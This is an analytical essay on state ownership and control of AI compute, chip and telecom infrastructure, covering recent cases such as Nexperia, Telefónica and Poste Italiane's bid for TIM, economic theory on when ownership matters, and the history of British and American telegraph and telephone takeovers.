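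Sanctions and export controls are a greater threat to continued service, and they can come from the European Union as well as the United States. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it that India had not imposed. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

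For a government, the operator is the main concern over the next month and the chip supplier over the next decade. An operator can stop a service immediately. If a chip supplier refuses further sales, the existing chips keep working, though the owner may lose software updates and spare parts and will fall behind as newer chips come out. JUPITER is therefore better protected against a sudden cut-off than Stargate UAE, even though both rely on Nvidia.

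### Nexperia: control without a purchase

The Dutch government took a very different approach with Nexperia, a chip maker based in Nijmegen. The company makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, not AI chips, and carmakers use hundreds of them in every vehicle. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought control of Nexperia in 2019.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the 1952 Goods Availability Act for the first time. His order let him block or reverse decisions by the chip maker Nexperia for up to a year while ordinary production continued. He cited serious failings in how the company was run and a risk that Europe would lose its technology and production capacity. The state bought no shares and took on none of the company's debts.

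In early October, at the request of some Nexperia executives, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. It also appointed a director with a deciding vote and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under the management of an independent administrator. Wingtech still owned those shares but could no longer vote them.

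The US role in this is disputed. The United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in 2024 and was about to extend the restrictions to its subsidiaries. According to court documents, US officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under American pressure.

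China responded within days by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The ban was effective because Nexperia made many of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain but sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging and testing. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, and other carmakers warned of shortages. The Dutch headquarters then stopped sending wafers to its own factory in Dongguan, in a dispute over payment and control. China began allowing some exports again in November, and Karremans suspended his order on the 19th.

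The court's measures stayed in place, and the legal dispute has since grown. In May 2026 Wingtech and a subsidiary announced a claim in Guangdong, China, which they provisionally valued at about €1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026). A Chinese court then froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan (about $318 million) belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch maker of chip equipment. The freeze includes Nexperia's shares in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Nexperia said that its daily operations would not suffer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. In November Nexperia said it was suing Wingtech and Zhang for damages in the Netherlands.

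On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, barring it from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordering it to withdraw certain claims in China, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reports. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech's shares fell 8.6% on 16 November and had by then lost more than 70% of their value that year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

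Wingtech may lose part of Nexperia. The court-appointed officials plan to find out whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but the officials deny planning to divide the company. If a sale goes ahead, Nexperia could pass from a Chinese owner to other private owners without the Dutch state having held a share.

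The Nexperia case is evidence that a government can take control of a company quickly and cheaply, but that this control may not extend abroad. The Dutch minister and court could decide who ran Nexperia's headquarters, but China could stop the products of its Chinese factory from leaving the country. A cloud company can often change or withdraw its service remotely, so its home government can exert control abroad, whereas chips have to pass through customs. For a manufacturer with plants in several countries, the location of the plants may matter more than the nationality of the owner.

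### State purchases of telecom and cable companies

Governments have also bought into networks in recent years, but AI competition was not the main motive for any of the four best-known deals, in Australia, Spain, France and Italy. Australia and Spain were reacting to actual or possible foreign buyers. France and Italy mainly wanted control over undersea cables and the companies that make or run them. A separate takeover in Italy is more closely connected to AI.

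Australia acted first, in 2021, when Telstra, the country's largest telecom company, agreed to buy Digicel Pacific, the leading mobile operator in Papua New Guinea and several smaller Pacific states. Telstra had little commercial reason to do it alone, but the Australian government feared that a Chinese state-owned company would buy the business, which could have let China spy on the region's communications and gain more influence over its governments. The government's export finance agency provided US$1.33 billion of the US$1.6 billion initial price in loans and similar securities. Telstra paid the other US$270 million and got all the ordinary shares when the deal closed in July 2022.

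Telstra owns and runs Digicel Pacific, while the Australian government carries much of the financial risk. If the company lost half its value, Telstra's investment could be worth nothing and the government could lose money too. The government accepted that risk to keep a particular buyer out without having to run a phone company in six countries itself.

Spain bought shares directly in Telefónica, its largest telecom company and a supplier to its armed forces. In September 2023 Saudi Telecom, which the Saudi state controls, announced that it had built up a 9.9% interest in the company. It had bought 4.9% as shares and the rest through financial contracts, which kept its direct holding below the level that required Spanish approval. Spain's government responded by telling its state holding company, SEPI, to buy up to 10%, which it reached in May 2024 after spending almost €2.3 billion. Spain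 later let Saudi Telecom convert its contracts into shares, so SEPI's purchase balanced the Saudi stake without removing it.

Spain's stake in Telefónica is about the same size as the US government's stake in Intel, but Spain has used its far more actively. In January 2025 SEPI pushed for a new chairman, and Telefónica's board replaced José María Álvarez-Pallete with Marc Murtra, who had led the partly state-owned defence company Indra. The other large shareholders went along with the change. A 10% holding can bring a lot of power if its owner can vote freely and has allies, but Intel's contract with the US government limits how the government can vote its shares.

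At the end of 2024, the French state bought 80% of Alcatel Submarine Networks, one of only a few companies in the world that can make, lay and repair long undersea cables. The seller was Nokia, the Finnish network equipment maker, which had wanted to sell the company. The deal valued the whole company at €350 million. Nokia kept 20% and a seat on the board for a transitional period, after which the state plans to buy the rest. French ministers presented the deal as a matter of sovereignty over strategic infrastructure. Undersea cables carry AI traffic along with everything else, but the case for the purchase would have been much the same without AI, because France wanted to keep one of the few companies that can repair them.

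Italy wants a majority stake in Sparkle, a subsidiary of the telecom company TIM whose international cable network connects Italy with the rest of Europe, the Middle East and the Americas. In April 2025 TIM agreed to sell Sparkle for about €700 million to a company in which the finance ministry would hold 70% and Retelit, an Italian fibre operator owned by a Spanish investment fund, would hold 30%. The government was concerned about the security of the cables. Sparkle's incoming chief executive comes from the Italian arm of Rheinmetall, a German defence group, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Sparkle*.

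The sale has taken much longer than planned because Sparkle also operates in the United States and needs approval from the US telecom regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. A state may therefore need another government's permission even when it buys from a willing domestic seller. TIM's chief executive, Pietro Labriola, said in June 2026 that the EU had given its approvals and partly blamed the US government shutdown for the delay, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Tim*. *Sparkle, la cessione resta bloccata negli Usa* (Camera, 2026) reports that the parties had to extend their deadline to 14 October. In November Labriola told analysts that the American review had reached its last step and that he expected to close by the end of the year, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. After a meeting on 20 November, the parties set 30 November as the date for another update, according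 to Telecompaper's *TIM extends deadline on delayed Sparkle sale*.

While the ministry waited, Poste Italiane, the state-controlled postal company and already TIM's largest shareholder, bid for TIM itself. In March 2026 it offered €10.8 billion in cash and shares. Its stated aim was to build "Italy's largest connected infrastructure platform", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *TIM board approves Poste Italiane's 10.8 bln euro bid*. By late September Poste held 85.82% of TIM, short of the 90% it needed to take the company private, according to Telecompaper's *Poste Italiane ups TIM stake to nearly 86%*.

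Poste's purchase of TIM is the largest of the network purchases and the closest to nationalisation in the strict sense, although private investors also own part of Poste. It excludes TIM's landline network, which TIM sold in 2024 to a group led by the American investment firm KKR, with the finance ministry as a minority investor. Poste gets a mobile network, a large business customer base, and TIM's data centres and cloud services. TIM also helped found the company that runs a secure cloud for Italian public bodies, and Poste now wants to lead that project, according to il Giornale's *Poste conquista Tim, in cassaforte l'85,8%* (2026).

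*Poste ricavi record, con Tim nasce la connecting platform AI* (Licata, 2026) describes Poste's plan for a combined platform that uses AI, and reports that the merger is expected to produce at least €700 million in savings and extra income. But much of the business case would hold for any merger of two companies with millions of shared customers, and AI seems to be one of several uses for the combined infrastructure. The takeover also means that, if the Americans approve the Sparkle sale, the finance ministry will buy control of the cables from a company that the state already controls through Poste.

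## What reasons are given, and which of them call for ownership?

Apart from AI safety, people give six main reasons for state control of computing and telecom infrastructure: secure supply in a crisis, freedom from foreign pressure, natural monopoly, too little private investment, a public share of AI profits, and public legitimacy. For most of these, a contract, a rule or a tax would achieve much of the aim without a change of owner. Ownership adds most when the government needs to control an asset in ways that nobody could specify in advance, as it might in a war.

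### When ownership matters

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a company to do it. If a contract could cover every eventuality, ownership wouldn't matter, because the government could get the same result either way. Real contracts have gaps, and the owner has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, known as residual control rights.

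In their model, a manager runs a facility such as a prison and can work on cutting costs or on improving quality. Cutting costs also lowers quality in ways that don't breach the contract. A private owner can make the cuts without asking anyone and keeps all the savings, while the public bears the loss of quality. But to get paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate a new price with the government, and in the model they split the gain equally.

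A public manager needs the government's approval to cut costs or improve quality. The government takes any lost quality into account, so a harmful cut earns the manager little. But the manager gets at most half the gain from a good idea, and less if the government could hire someone else to carry it out.

A private owner gets the full savings from the cut, c, and half the value of the improvement, β/2. A public manager gets λ(c − b)/2 from the cut and λβ/2 from the improvement, where b is the quality lost and λ is the share of an idea's value that depends on keeping this particular manager. Either goes ahead only if the reward is greater than the cost of the effort.

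In an invented example, a data centre runs AI systems for the government. Its manager could save money by removing spare cooling equipment and cutting the night shift, or could develop software that moves urgent work to another site when the power fails. The contract covers neither, and λ is one half.

| Invented figures, $ million | Cost cut | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the manager's effort | 5 | 4 |
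| Savings, or value of the improvement | 20 | 12 |
| Quality lost | 18 | 0 |
| Private owner's net gain | 20 − 5 = 15 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Public manager's net gain | 0.5 − 5 = −4.5 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Net gain to society | 20 − 18 − 5 = −3 | 12 − 4 = 8 |

The private owner does both, and society gains $5 million overall. The public manager does neither, so society gains nothing. Private ownership is better here even though it leads to a harmful cut. But if the software were worth only $6 million, the private owner's half would no longer cover the effort. The owner would make only the harmful cut, society would lose $3 million, and public ownership would be better.

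In this model, private ownership always lowers costs, but it can raise or lower quality. The case for public ownership is strongest when cost cuts do a lot of hidden damage and there is little to gain from innovation. Competition favours private supply if customers can judge quality and switch. Politicians may privatise too much if they are corrupt, because they can extract larger bribes from a buyer, or too little if they want to reward public-sector unions.

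*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes the 1997 model's explanation of why public managers have weak incentives. The model assumes that they are easier to replace, while the paper attributes their weak incentives to their lack of control rights and to governments' greater willingness to cover their overspending. If the paper is right, giving the managers of a state data centre secure jobs wouldn't be enough to make them innovate.

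Hart and colleagues concluded that private companies should usually make weapons, because innovation is very important and the government can specify and test a weapon's performance. They thought the government should run foreign policy and the armed forces itself, because its needs there change unpredictably and a private owner could demand a large payment each time.

Buying AI chips is like buying weapons, since a contract can specify the chips' speed, memory and delivery date. But running the computers that an army relies on during a war is more like running part of the army.

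The model also suggests that the right to use an asset can matter more than legal title. If a government owns a data centre but leases it to a company for ten years, the company has the residual control rights during the lease. A government may therefore have more control over a private site it temporarily requisitions than over one it owns but has leased out.

### Supply in a crisis

A government may suddenly need much more compute, for example during a large cyberattack, after other customers have already taken the available chips. In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Dodge (2024) proposed that the US president use the 1950 Act to buy graphics processors for a publicly owned cloud. The Act lets the president buy essential goods or commit to buying them, and it allows priority orders for goods that are scarce and essential to national defence. The government would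 own the chips but wouldn't need to own Nvidia or a cloud company.

Congress put only $588 million into the Act's fund in the 2024 fiscal year. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) gives a price of $40,000 for one of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that price, the whole sum would buy about 14,700 chips, fewer than Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has, and leave nothing for buildings or power.

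Priority orders also take chips from other buyers. Dodge accepts that they could displace important private uses, and cites a 2022 US government report that gave makers of medical equipment as an example. The orders also work only on companies that have to obey them. Britain can't order Nvidia to serve it first. An American order can move the US government up Nvidia's queue, but it can't make a factory in Taiwan produce more.

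Reserved capacity may be a better preparation than a stockpile because chips go out of date quickly. The government would pay a cloud company for the right to take over an agreed number of chips at short notice. In the meantime, other customers could use them at a discount if they accepted interruptions. Training an AI model suits this arrangement fairly well, since developers regularly save their progress and can restart later.

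A harder case is an owner that doesn't want to help and has no contract requiring it to. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, give the example of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld the service to prevent a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Sitaraman and Pascal ask whether one person should be able to undermine US policy in a major war. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, replies that Musk is not an agent of the government. Lockwood also doubts that a successful company would withhold critical services over a political disagreement, since it would still have to deal with later governments.

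Lockwood is probably right about most companies most of the time, but a government planning for a war has to consider the exceptions. A better contract could have covered the area where Ukraine needed Starlink, but not every later disagreement. Requisition deals with many of these cases, but it works less well if the state needs to prepare in secret or control the system continuously, or if the engineers refuse to cooperate. So a government has a good reason to own the computers that run its most sensitive military systems. It can build its own, so even this is not a reason to take over a commercial cloud.

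### Freedom from foreign pressure

S. Yash Kalash, a senior fellow at the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, sees the same motive behind programmes in India, Europe, the Gulf and China in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026). According to Kalash, no serious state wants its economy, defence and public services to depend entirely on private or foreign AI infrastructure.

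The right instrument depends on where the pressure might come from. If the danger is a foreign takeover, a golden share or a general limit on foreign ownership would be enough to prevent it. Asad Ramzanali, in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology), suggests keeping foreign companies below 25% of the ownership, profits or board control of American cloud companies. But neither measure lets a government make a company build another data centre or keep an unprofitable cable in service.

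If the danger is that a foreign operator will obey its own government, the state can hire a domestic one. Ownership is useful where no domestic company can or will do the work, and the state may then have to build the capacity itself. Nationalising data centres does nothing about the danger that a foreign supplier will stop selling chips.

### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is a standard example, because a second set of pipes under the same streets would cost about as much as the first, and each set would carry only part of the water. Competition is wasteful in such a market, but an unregulated monopolist can overcharge, so governments have often regulated or owned such companies.

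Narechania and Sitaraman argue that cloud computing also tends towards concentration. Data centres are expensive to build, and developers prefer to write software for the clouds with the most users. Customers find it hard to leave, since they may have to rewrite their software and pay "egress fees" to take their data elsewhere. Some businesses have said even a 20% discount wouldn't persuade them to switch. Amazon has 29% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

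That is an oligopoly, and it's doubtful that it is a natural monopoly. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues only that AI models aren't one, and deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing. Its argument relies partly on the cost of training a model, which it says halves every eight months, and that part doesn't apply to buildings or cables.

But another of their points does apply to data centres. High fixed costs alone don't create a natural monopoly, because once one factory is full, a second company may be able to build the next one just as cheaply. Data centres fill up too, and doubling their capacity takes roughly twice the chips and power. Local fibre networks are much closer to natural monopolies, since a rival has to dig up the same streets to reach the same homes.

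Ramzanali proposes several remedies that would leave the cloud in private hands. The strongest would make Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell their cloud businesses, so that no company would own both the infrastructure and the AI services that depend on it. Neutrality rules, like those for telephone companies and other common carriers, would make cloud companies serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms. He would also require free and timely data transfers between clouds.

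These remedies address the practices that Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* criticises, such as deals that give particular AI developers large amounts of computing power free or at steep discounts. The Italian telecoms company TIM separated its business in the way Ramzanali wants when it sold its landline network.

Lockwood doubts that integration is such a threat, and points out that Nvidia has done better than Intel without owning factories. Equal treatment is also hard to enforce when chips are scarce, because a regulator has to decide who should wait. Hart and colleagues treat regulation as another incomplete contract, with the same gaps. Still, in a market with three large competitors and many smaller ones, the remedies seem worth trying before nationalisation. The case for public ownership is stronger for a local network whose customers have no alternative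 and whose owner keeps finding ways around the rules.

Concentration makes cloud outages more disruptive, and nationalisation could make this worse. In October 2025, human errors at Amazon and Microsoft caused outages that cut some people off from their bank accounts and took down airline and supermarket websites. If the state merged the big clouds into one, a single error could affect the customers of all of them.

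### Too little private investment

Companies invest where they expect customers to pay. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that they will therefore put too little into public goods, and compare the billions of dollars spent on choosing which videos and advertisements people see with the much smaller effort to improve veterans' benefits. It is hard to argue that American companies are investing too little in data centres overall, since by some estimates that investment supported 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. The argument is stronger for particular users, such as academics, or for countries where no company wants to build.

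Grants and subsidised computing time are the lightest remedy, and India already uses them. Sitaraman and Pascal go further and propose a "public option", which *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) defines as a government effort to create and run AI resources that coexist with private ones. In the version proposed for the United States, the government would build and run its own data centres, hire its own experts and train models on public data. Sitaraman and Pascal criticise a pilot programme that gives American researchers access to compute for depending on contributions from the dominant AI companies.

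A public cloud would let the government run its own work if private companies charged too much or refused to do it. It would also give officials first-hand knowledge of what computing costs, which would help them negotiate. The effect on prices for everyone else would depend on the cloud's size. A public cloud with 1% of the world's AI compute could help many researchers but would take few customers from Amazon.

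Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, thinks the biggest obstacle is staff. Sitaraman and Pascal expect a "more affordable mission-driven staff", which Lockwood calls absurd given what AI companies pay. He also points out that the Department of Energy already provides national supercomputers through contractors. The staffing objection is a good one against a government that wants to make everything itself, from chips to applications. It is less of a problem for a public cloud that hires contractors to run government-owned machines. But the government would then have to keep the right to decide how the contractors use the machines, as Hart and colleagues say of leases.

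### A public share of the profits

Senator Bernie Sanders's 50% levy and OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would both give the public a share of the gains from AI. Kalash argues that if public compute, energy or chip access helps to create a valuable company, the public should get part of the value in return. He cites reports that India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, an Indian developer that has received public support.

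A government that only wants money can tax companies instead of owning them. The US corporation tax takes 21% of taxable profits, roughly what a 21% non-voting stake would bring in if the company paid out all its profits. Congress could raise the rate or add a tax on unusually high profits.

Owning shares has an advantage over taxing profits when a company's value rises long before its profits do. OpenAI expected annualised revenue of $20 billion around the end of 2025 but no profits soon, so a tax on its profits would have raised nothing. By contrast, the US government's stake in Intel grew from about $10 billion to $50 billion by June 2026, according to a Reuters columnist. Shares can also lose value, and the public then bears part of the loss.

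None of this requires voting rights. Kalash suggests that a public fund hold small non-voting stakes or warrants. The fund could pay for retraining or public compute or, most directly, pay dividends to citizens.

### Public legitimacy

Kalash's main argument is about trust. AI companies are asking the public to let their systems into schools, hospitals, courts and armies, at a time when many people resent large technology companies. He thinks a limited public stake would let the companies show that they are giving something back. The stake might also cost them less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up.

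He also sees a danger that companies could use the stake to buy political favours, so he wants an independent fund to hold the shares, with few or no votes and no say over what AI models produce. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law and no automatic rescue. For critical public services, contracts would require a company to keep the service going and to place essential model infrastructure or safety documents in escrow with a third party in case the company fails.

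A passive stake may not produce the trust Kalash hopes for. He cites no evidence that it would, and many of the complaints he lists, such as surveillance and misinformation, are about company conduct that a shareholder without votes can't change.

Other supporters of public equity want control for this reason. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026) quotes one who calls "greater democratic control" a bigger reason than money, and asks whether other governments should then take stakes too. The question is fair because people all over the world use American AI models, and an American public fund would give those outside the US no say. Within one country, laws that apply to every company give voters more control than a 5% holding in a few of them.

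### The opponents' case and the reply

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejects both full government ownership and small equity stakes. He argues that competition is how people discover which technologies and companies work. If the government were a co-owner, he says, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical solutions get developed, and the industry would stagnate. He prefers broad-based taxes and general regulation.

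The Cato Institute objects that owning shares in AI companies would give the US government a conflict of interest, because it already regulates those companies, buys from them and can prosecute them. DeHaven (2026), in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, compares this to a referee having a financial stake in the teams. He adds that Norway and Alaska, which Sanders cites as models, built their funds from oil and mineral revenues that their governments already controlled, not by taking shares from private companies.

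Some critics on the other side of politics agree about the conflict. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that if Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public fund's stake would double too, and the fund's managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Norway's fund owns large stakes in oil companies, which doesn't seem to have made them greener.

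The conflict of interest is real, but taxes create a weaker version of it, because a treasury that collects 21% of a company's profits also benefits when the company sells more chips. Thierer's argument about discovery is strongest against nationalising the whole industry. It is much weaker against a public cloud that competes with private ones, or against public ownership of a local fibre network where there was already little competition.

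Airbus, R Street's other example, is also less one-sided than *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* suggests. The paper presents the company, which European governments helped to create in the 1970s, as a case of politics coming before engineering, but Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025.

*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) replies that critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". Kalash offers a more practical answer to the conflict of interest, which is to keep the shares away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. This would help, but a later government could change the rules, and it would be most tempted to do so in a crisis. The Commerce Department has promised to vote with Intel's board, but the exceptions to that promise already leave it some room to vote against the board.

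## What happened when states took over telegraphs and telephones?

Governments have owned or run communications networks before, under pressures similar to those AI companies face. Britain bought its inland telegraphs in 1870, which made telegrams cheaper but lost taxpayers money for most of the next 36 years. The United States took control of its telephones and telegraphs in August 1918 and gave them back after a year of higher prices, strikes and a deficit.

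### The case against Britain's telegraph companies

In the 1860s private companies carried Britain's telegrams, mostly over wires beside the railways. Since 1856, chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, had been calling for the state to buy the companies. They pressed harder after 1865, when the companies jointly ended a flat rate of one shilling (a twentieth of a pound) for 20 words between some large cities. After that, a message travelling more than 200 miles cost two shillings.

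The government asked Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, to investigate, and in 1866 he recommended that the state buy the telegraph companies. Businesses had complained of high charges, delays, and offices that were far from town centres and closed for much of the day. Many districts had no office at all, while rival companies ran two or three lines along the same routes. The government proposed to charge a shilling for a telegram over any distance and to double the number of offices. Scudamore promised that the service would pay for itself from the start.

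Victorians generally disliked nationalisation, as Foreman-Peck (2018) notes in *Competition, Co-operation and Nationalisation in the Nineteenth Century Telegraph System*, first published in 1989. His research supports part of the complaint against the telegraph companies. Their offices clustered together and handled few messages each, which he takes as a sign that competition was doing harm. The companies sometimes fought over prices and sometimes cooperated. But they also increased the number of public messages about a hundredfold between 1850 and 1868.

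Meyer's *The British State Telegraphs* (1907), written partly to warn Americans against public ownership, is the most hostile account of the purchase. Meyer shows that Scudamore used statistics carelessly. Scudamore reported that Belgians sent one telegram for every 37 letters and the British one for every 121, but the British wrote five times as many letters per person. The gap was much smaller relative to population, with Belgium sending one telegram a year for every 4.25 people and the United Kingdom one for every 5.3.

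Belgium's telegraph finances were also a warning. When the government halved the price of a domestic telegram, traffic rose 85%, but in 1866 each message cost 18 cents to handle and brought in less than 12. Income from foreign messages had to cover the loss. The average return on Belgium's telegraph investment fell from 13.5% a year in 1863–65 to 2.8% in 1866–69.

As an alternative, the British companies proposed to merge and have Parliament limit their charges and dividends. They could exceed the dividend limit only if they also cut prices. Some gas and water companies already worked under similar rules, and Meyer thinks such rules would have been enough. The plan would probably have ended the duplication without a state purchase, but it is unclear how many unprofitable rural offices a merged company would have opened.

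### What Britain paid

A general election was coming in 1868, and both main parties had committed themselves to buying the telegraphs, which put the companies in a strong position. The government first offered them what they had invested, about £2.3 million, plus allowances for future profits and for the compulsory sale. They refused this, and then refused the highest price their shares had reached on the stock exchange plus an allowance for future profits. They accepted the third offer, 20 times their profits for the year to June 1868. Before investors began to bet on a state purchase, shares in the largest company had never sold for more than 14 times its annual dividend.

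Scudamore argued that profits were growing by at least 10% a year, so waiting would only raise the price. But the profits were a poor guide to what the companies were worth. Foreman-Peck attributes part of the increase to lower spending on maintenance and an end to expansion after 1866, when the debate over nationalisation began. Because the price was set at 20 times profits, every £1 of maintenance that a company put off in the valuation year could add £20 to its price. Meyer says the valuers made full allowance for wear in 1868 and 1869. The Post Office later spent more than £500,000 repairing that wear.

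The railways' claims were a bigger surprise. Most of the telegraph lines stood on railway land, under leases that had nearly 24 years left on average. When the leases ended, the railways could demand higher rents or go into the telegraph business themselves, so the government had to buy out these rights too. When the Commons approved the bill in principle, Scudamore didn't yet know enough about the leases to estimate the cost. In 1869 the government expected to pay the railways £700,000. It settled the last claims in 1879, and Meyer infers from later official statements that the railways got £2 million or slightly more.

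Two MPs, George Goschen and George Leeman, had warned that the estimates were too low. The government had made deals with almost everyone who had objected to the bill, so no lawyer remained to argue the other side and the two MPs had to cross-examine the witnesses themselves. The table converts Meyer's figures at his approximate rate of $5 to the pound.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to telegraph companies and railways | £6 million at most (1868) | About £8 million |
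| Railways' share | £700,000 (1869) | About £2 million |
| Rearranging and extending the lines | £200,000 (1868), then £300,000 (1869) | About £1.7 million by 1873, excluding repairs |
| Telegrams in 1870–71 | 8.8 million (1869) | 9.85 million |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 51–56% | 92.5% on average to 1901 |

A much more accurate estimate than the official figures was available. In 1867 the economist William Stanley Jevons, who supported the purchase, had put the cost of improving and extending the lines at £2.5 million.

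### Cheaper telegrams and lasting losses

The Post Office took over the telegraphs in February 1870, and customers got lower prices and more offices. Two years later it examined 7,000 messages sent from large cities and found that they had cost an average of 27 cents in Meyer's dollars. At the companies' 1865 rates, they would have cost 52 cents. London had 95 telegraph offices in 1869 and 334 by the end of 1870. The number of telegrams rose from about 6.5 million in 1869 to 19.3 million in 1874–75. That was growth of roughly 22% a year, compared with 16% under the companies between 1855 and 1866. Growth slowed to about 7% a year over the following five years.

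Costs rose even faster than traffic. Scudamore had cited the success of the penny post, which cut the price of letters in 1840. But although the number of letters more than doubled in a year, the Post Office's net revenue from them fell by more than two-thirds and didn't recover until 1863. Telegrams were even less suited to deep price cuts. As Jevons explained in *Methods of Social Reform*, a postman can deliver many more letters on one round at little extra cost, but clerks had to handle every telegram separately.

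By 1875 Jevons was disillusioned with the results. Between 1870 and 1874 telegraph traffic had grown by 81% but running costs had grown by 110%, even though a new technique had doubled the capacity of many wires. He also doubted whether the extra messages were worth encouraging, and complained that men had telegraphed for a clean pocket handkerchief.

By 1906, the telegraphs had earned enough to pay the interest on their debt only in 1870–71 and from 1879–80 to 1883–84, and the unpaid interest had reached about £4.5 million. Meyer argues that the high purchase price does not explain this shortfall. In 1880–81 the telegraphs made enough to pay 3.25% on £13.9 million, a sum larger than the state had invested in them. From 1892 to 1906 their running costs exceeded their revenue, so they would have lost money even if the state had paid nothing for them.

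Meyer mainly blames Parliament. In 1883 the Commons voted, against the government's wishes, to cut the minimum price of a telegram from a shilling to sixpence. MPs also pressed for higher pay for telegraph staff, who could vote and had well-organised unions. One union leader said nearly 450 of the 670 MPs elected in 1906 had promised to support an inquiry into postal wages. Newspapers had campaigned for the purchase, and Scudamore gave them a special rate that he considered unprofitable.

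This evidence about costs is strong, but Meyer gives too little weight to what customers gained. If people saved 25 cents on each of the 6.5 million telegrams they were already sending in 1869, they saved about £325,000 a year, while the unpaid interest averaged about £125,000. The saving is probably an overestimate, because messages from large cities tended to travel a long way and the companies' prices had been falling quickly before the purchase. Still, customers may have gained more than taxpayers lost, although people who never sent a telegram helped to pay for those who did.

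### The American takeover

By 1913 the United States was the only major country whose telephones were privately owned. Albert Burleson, who became postmaster general that year, wanted the government to own both the telephones and the telegraphs. He said so in his first annual report, and in 1914 he sent the Senate nearly 150 pages of argument. AT&T, the largest telephone company, campaigned against the idea. President Woodrow Wilson, whose earlier academic work had favoured regulation in most cases, did not pursue government ownership.

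The First World War gave Burleson another chance. In June 1918 he told Congress that the government needed control of the wires to stop spies from using them and to keep the system from being paralysed. He and other officials also warned that a strike would damage the war effort.

Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, find no emergency that required a takeover. The United States had been at war for more than a year. The navy had taken over radio at the start, while the telephone companies had kept operating as before. A telegraph union had called a strike for 8 July 1918 but postponed it at the government's request. The head of Western Union, the main telegraph company, told senators he saw no need to take over the telegraphs and even less need to take over the telephones. Wilson assured Congress he would use the power to take them over only if there was a telegraph strike. He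 signed the law granting that power on 16 July and used it six days later, although there was no strike.

The timing of later steps also suggests the war was not Burleson's only reason. He took control of the undersea cables on 18 November, a week after the fighting ended, under a proclamation dated 2 November. On 29 November he drafted a statement in Wilson's voice urging Congress to buy all the companies (Burleson, 1918, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*). Burleson valued their property at no more than about $1.8 billion, two-thirds of it AT&T's Bell System.

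The draft had a serious economic argument. Competing telephone companies often didn't connect with each other, so hundreds of thousands of people paid for two telephones, and hundreds of thousands more couldn't call some people in their own town. Burleson also thought the purchase could pay for itself in about 25 years, because the government could borrow more cheaply than the companies and put the difference toward the purchase price. At a borrowing rate of 4.25%, for example, this would work as long as customers were already paying the companies' investors a return of about 6.6%.

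### A year under the Post Office

The Post Office lacked the staff and experience to run a telephone network. Burleson told the companies' employees to carry on as before, and in December 1918 he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, became his confidential adviser. The shareholders kept ownership, so the takeover was a requisition.

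Under the October 1918 contract, the government agreed to pay AT&T's taxes, maintain its property, keep up its dividend of $8 a share and cover any losses from the network. AT&T continued to get a 4.5% fee from its local companies, and the government allowed 5.72% a year for depreciation. Janson and Yoo conclude that the government guaranteed AT&T's earlier rate of return while taking on all the risk.

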